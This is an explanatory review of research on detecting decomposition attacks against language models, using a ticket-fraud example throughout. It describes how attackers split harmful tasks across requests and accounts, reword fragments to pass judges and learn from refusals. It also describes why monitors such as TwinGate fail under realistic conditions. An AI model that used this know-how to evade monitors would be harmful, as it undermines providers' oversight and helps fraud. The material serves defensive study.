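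In one respect the test was easier than real use. The store already contained all the other fragments of each task, including those an attacker would send later. In real use, the store would contain only one earlier fragment when the ticket seller asks the second question.

Even a perfect search may group questions from four strangers. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may block honest users in this way. They present it as a tool for monitoring and deciding what to examine further, not as a complete defence.

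### Blocking on a match with any earlier request

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, built a system with two small encoders, which are models that produce embeddings. One represents the ordinary meaning of a request, and the other is trained to represent harmful purpose. The system makes its decisions without account information or a language model as judge.

The training for harmful purpose pulls fragments of the same harmful task together and pushes benign requests away from them, but it does not pull benign requests towards each other. The researchers also include the original harmful request, which an attacker would never send, as a common point for its fragments to gather around. The system performed considerably worse without it.

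If a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if the request's purpose embedding is close enough to that of any single earlier request. The first fragment of an attack therefore normally gets through, because it has nothing to match.

TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in about 77% of harmful tasks that were not in the training data, while refusing fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The first block came at fragment 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, and the rate rose to only 18% when the attacker had the encoder's weights and used them to avoid detection.

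The 0.2% rate is per request, so if errors were independent, someone who sent 50 requests a month would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each month.

Storage also limits these defences. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million past requests, and a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would reach that number in 100 minutes. By merging similar entries, the researchers could store only a quarter as many entries as requests with little loss of performance, even when they spread each attack's fragments as far apart as possible. Performance fell noticeably when they stored 15% as many entries as requests, and sharply at 10%. Providers can add hardware, but keeping every request indefinitely would also conflict with limits on how long they should hold personal data.

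The researchers took the benign requests in this test from general collections of instructions and removed anything marked unsafe. Few of these requests are likely to have covered the same information as the attackers' requests. Better training of the encoder would make TwinGate more likely to block innocent requests that do cover it. If the encoder had learned perfectly that ticket security and home printing can both serve ticket fraud, TwinGate would block a photographer who asked about printing the day after a fan asked about security features.

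### Twenty-four recreated campaigns

The tests so far used benchmark tasks. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) instead recreated 24 attack campaigns from published security reports, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Investigators had directly observed the attackers using language models in 13 of the 24. The researchers split each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, had a model reword each fragment until a judge accepted it on its own, and ran the fragments in a sandbox to check that the attack still worked.

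Their detector represents each action an agent takes with its tools as a point in a graph, and links actions that share a session, file or network address. Seven classifiers trained on these graphs reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of flags that are correct.

Shared files are useful evidence when agents work in a common environment, as they did in DecompBench, where the researchers had added files to carry results from one fragment to the next. Someone who copies answers out of a chat window by hand leaves no such files.

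The high scores may also partly reflect how the researchers made the data. The attack logs came from real runs in the sandbox, but a language model generated the benign logs. A classifier could learn to tell real logs from generated ones, and the researchers acknowledge there may be differences they did not measure. The test also appears to have used new variants of the same 24 campaigns, so it doesn't show whether the detector would recognise an entirely new campaign.

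### Ten policies and matched requests

Four months after TwinGate, its lead researcher and a partly different team published a much less encouraging trial. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on their collection of 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. Eight were practical defences, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor. Of the other two, one did nothing and one had privileged information about which piece of which task each request would supply.

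Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The researchers set each policy's threshold on one group of tasks and tested the policy on another. The table gives results for attackers who used a new account for every request and did not retry.

| Policy | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
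| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary of past requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to known fragments | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Privileged policy, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

No policy that stayed within the limits stopped the attacks. The adapted TwinGate and clustering monitor blocked nothing, because tuning produced no useful threshold within both limits. On 11 further task families that the researchers kept out of development, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt against every policy within the limits, and all succeeded on the second. The judge with a running summary cut attack success to 2.5% on those tasks, but it refused 65% of the matched benign requests.

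Attackers could also learn from refusals. In one simulation, an attacking program whose only feedback was whether each request had been answered raised its success rate to 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach. The service got no comparable feedback, because a refusal doesn't show whether the person refused was an attacker.

The results for the practical policies are weak evidence about the original systems. Four of the adapted defences used a judge with only two billion parameters, which read the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests began with more than 400 characters of background text, so the judge never reached their questions. The adapted TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, it became better at recognising which requests supplied part of a task, but it still had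 no usable threshold.

The privileged policy is more informative because it had none of these faults. It recognised every fragment and kept a record of every request, yet it had to refuse 22.3% of matched benign requests to stop all attacks, because an honest user's request could look like the last missing piece of an attack. When the researchers gave it a separate record for each account, it refused no honest users, but every attack succeeded.

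They also tested how well a judge does when it doesn't have to gather the requests itself. They gave a 35-billion-parameter model small sets of requests and asked whether each set would complete a harmful task. Its AUC was 0.758 across 120 scenarios. To catch every complete set, it would have had to flag 48.3% of the incomplete sets too. Linking requests better would therefore not be enough with this judge, though a stronger model might do better.

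### Why the results can all be right

The tests with encouraging results gave the system a reliable way to link requests, benign traffic that was easy to tell apart from the attacks, or both, but the ten-policy trial gave it neither.

| Test | What connected the fragments | What honest users asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Per-account buffer | A single account | Fragments of questions that models answer anyway |
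| Clustering monitor | Similar content and suspicion scores | Ordinary coding and web tasks |
| Purpose-trained retriever | Similar purpose | Other tasks, some with similar wording |
| TwinGate | Similar purpose | General instructions |
| *FragBench* | Shared sessions, files and addresses | Invented office and technical work |
| Ten-policy trial | Content only, with a new account each time | The same functions as the attacker |

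If no honest person in a test asks about ticket security, a system can refuse everyone who does and its false block rate will still be zero. The same system would do badly in a test full of fans and theatre volunteers. Sun and colleagues make this explicit by separating the two groups:

overall false block rate = s × m + (1 − s) × u

Here, s is the share of honest requests that match a fragment of some harmful task, m is the share of those matching requests that the system refuses, and u is the share of all other honest requests that it refuses. Suppose one honest request in 1,000 matches a fragment. A system that refused all of these and no other honest requests would have an overall false block rate of 0.1%, lower than TwinGate's 0.2%, even though it would turn away every honest person who wants the same information as an attacker.

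Which test is more realistic depends on the task. Some fragments concern specialised techniques that few people ask about, and refusing everyone who does might be acceptable if the harm is serious enough. Many more people ask about home printing, so refusing all of them would be harder to justify. No provider has published how much of its traffic matches fragments of harmful tasks, so these studies cannot show how a given system would perform in practice.

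### One attacker in 10,000 accounts

Even a system that links requests well has to find very few attackers among very many honest users. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a defence detects 80% of attackers while wrongly blocking 1% of honest accounts. A service with a million accounts would have these totals:

| | Accounts | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 80 |
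| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,079 blocked accounts, 80 belong to attackers. The *precision*, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 0.8%, so the service blocks roughly 125 honest accounts for every attacker's account it blocks. For half of its blocks to be correct at the same detection rate, the service could block only about one in 12,500 honest accounts.

A high score on a balanced test can hide this problem. In *FragBench*, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.96 over all campaigns together. When Mehta and colleagues compared each campaign separately with all the benign actions, its accuracy stayed close to 95%, but its F1 ranged from 0.81 for two of the larger campaigns to 0.06 for one with very few harmful actions. When harmful actions are that rare, wrongly flagging a small share of the benign actions produces far more false flags than correct ones.

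The provider could use the flags to choose accounts for a second check. If this check confirmed 90% of the flagged attackers and only 1% of the flagged honest users, the service would block 72 attackers and about 100 honest users, a precision of 42%. The second check has to use evidence that the first did not, because another model reading the same requests would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging the theatre volunteer.

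### Bringing earlier sessions into the model's context

All these systems work outside the model that answers, but memory features can involve the model itself. When an assistant adds saved notes or past chats to its input, the model's distribution over replies becomes p(y | h, m), where h is the current session and m is the retrieved text. If the ticket seller and the photographer each type the same printing question into a new session, the model can receive different inputs, because only the seller's history contains questions about ticket security and resale sites.

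This would let training address part of setting B, where the fragments are in separate sessions. A developer could write examples in which the current session contains one fragment, the retrieved text contains the others, and the desired reply is a refusal or a narrower answer. The hard negatives would also need invented histories. Liao and colleagues cite memory features as a sign that searching across sessions is technically realistic, but they give the retrieved requests to a separate judge and do not train the answering model on them.

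Memory features are designed for convenience, so a question about home printing may retrieve the user's printer model but not a question they asked last month about tickets. A retriever trained to find related fragments of a request, such as IntentAlign-MiniLM, would be better suited to linking the two questions, but it still could not find fragments sent from other accounts.

Longer histories also make honest users look more suspicious. Few people ask all four ticket questions in one session, but more will do so over a year. If an honest user had a 10% chance of asking each question during the year, independently of the others, one user in 10,000 would ask all four, which is as many people as there are attackers in the example above. The real number would probably be higher, because someone who asks one question about tickets is likely to ask others.

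People also tell assistants about their health, legal problems and relationships. A defence based on memory has to keep these records and search them for signs of wrongdoing, possibly long after the conversation. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve. The buffer stores less because it keeps only suspicious requests, but the provider still holds a record of those requests for each customer.

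### Raising the cost of a new identity

Sun and colleagues suggest using payment, reputation, rate limits and privacy-protecting credentials to make up for information missing from the requests. Each makes it harder for one person to appear as several unrelated people, but some work better than others against split tasks.

A limit on the number of requests would hardly affect the ticket seller, who needs only four answers. It would help more against attackers who keep trying after a refusal. Even when the service recognises its established honest customers, a policy that refuses 1% of matched requests stops every attack only if attackers get one attempt per fragment. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeed, and with sixteen, 92% do. Limiting retries works only if the attacker cannot open another account.

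Charging for new accounts can make them expensive, but a split task doesn't need many. In Sun and colleagues' trial on unfamiliar tasks, when no defence was in place, an attack used an average of about 3.5 accounts, one for each request. A $20 charge per account would add about $70. This might discourage someone hoping to sell a few fake tickets, but not a state-sponsored group. It would also put off honest people with little money who only want to ask one question.

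Identity checks link accounts more reliably. A provider could limit the privacy loss by checking only accounts that a monitor has flagged. In the example with a million accounts, it would ask 10,079 people for identification and leave the other 99% alone. If nine in ten of the flagged honest users completed the check, about 1,000 would lose access, compared with 9,999 if the provider blocked every flagged account. Some attackers would pass too, but the provider could then link their later accounts to the same person.

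The tenth of users who fail or refuse such a check would disproportionately include people without accepted documents and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists or dissidents. A privacy-protecting credential could help some of them by letting a trusted issuer confirm that someone has only one account without telling the AI company who they are. The issuer would still have to identify people, and account holders could lend or sell their credentials.

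### Restricting capabilities and the use of answers

A provider can instead restrict what an account can obtain. Sun and colleagues suggest sandboxes, restricted tools and permissions limited to a particular purpose. For example, a security tester might get permission to examine one company's systems, and the agent's tools would then be blocked from connecting to any others. This control doesn't depend on recognising a harmful plan, so it still works if the tester splits the job into innocent-looking steps. But independent researchers and students may find it difficult to get permission.

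Sandboxes go further by controlling what leaves the service. If an agent runs code in the provider's environment and returns only approved results, the user cannot take the code from several sessions and combine it elsewhere. This suits some kinds of data analysis, but most programmers need the code itself. Checking answers before release also takes time, because the service must either hold back the text until the check is finished or risk showing part of an answer that it later blocks.

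For ordinary information, the most practical control may lie outside the model. A resale site that checks each ticket number with the venue can stop the seller's fakes however the seller learned to print them, and the photographer can still ask about printing. But the site has to persuade venues to share their records, and it can't stop fakes sold in the street.
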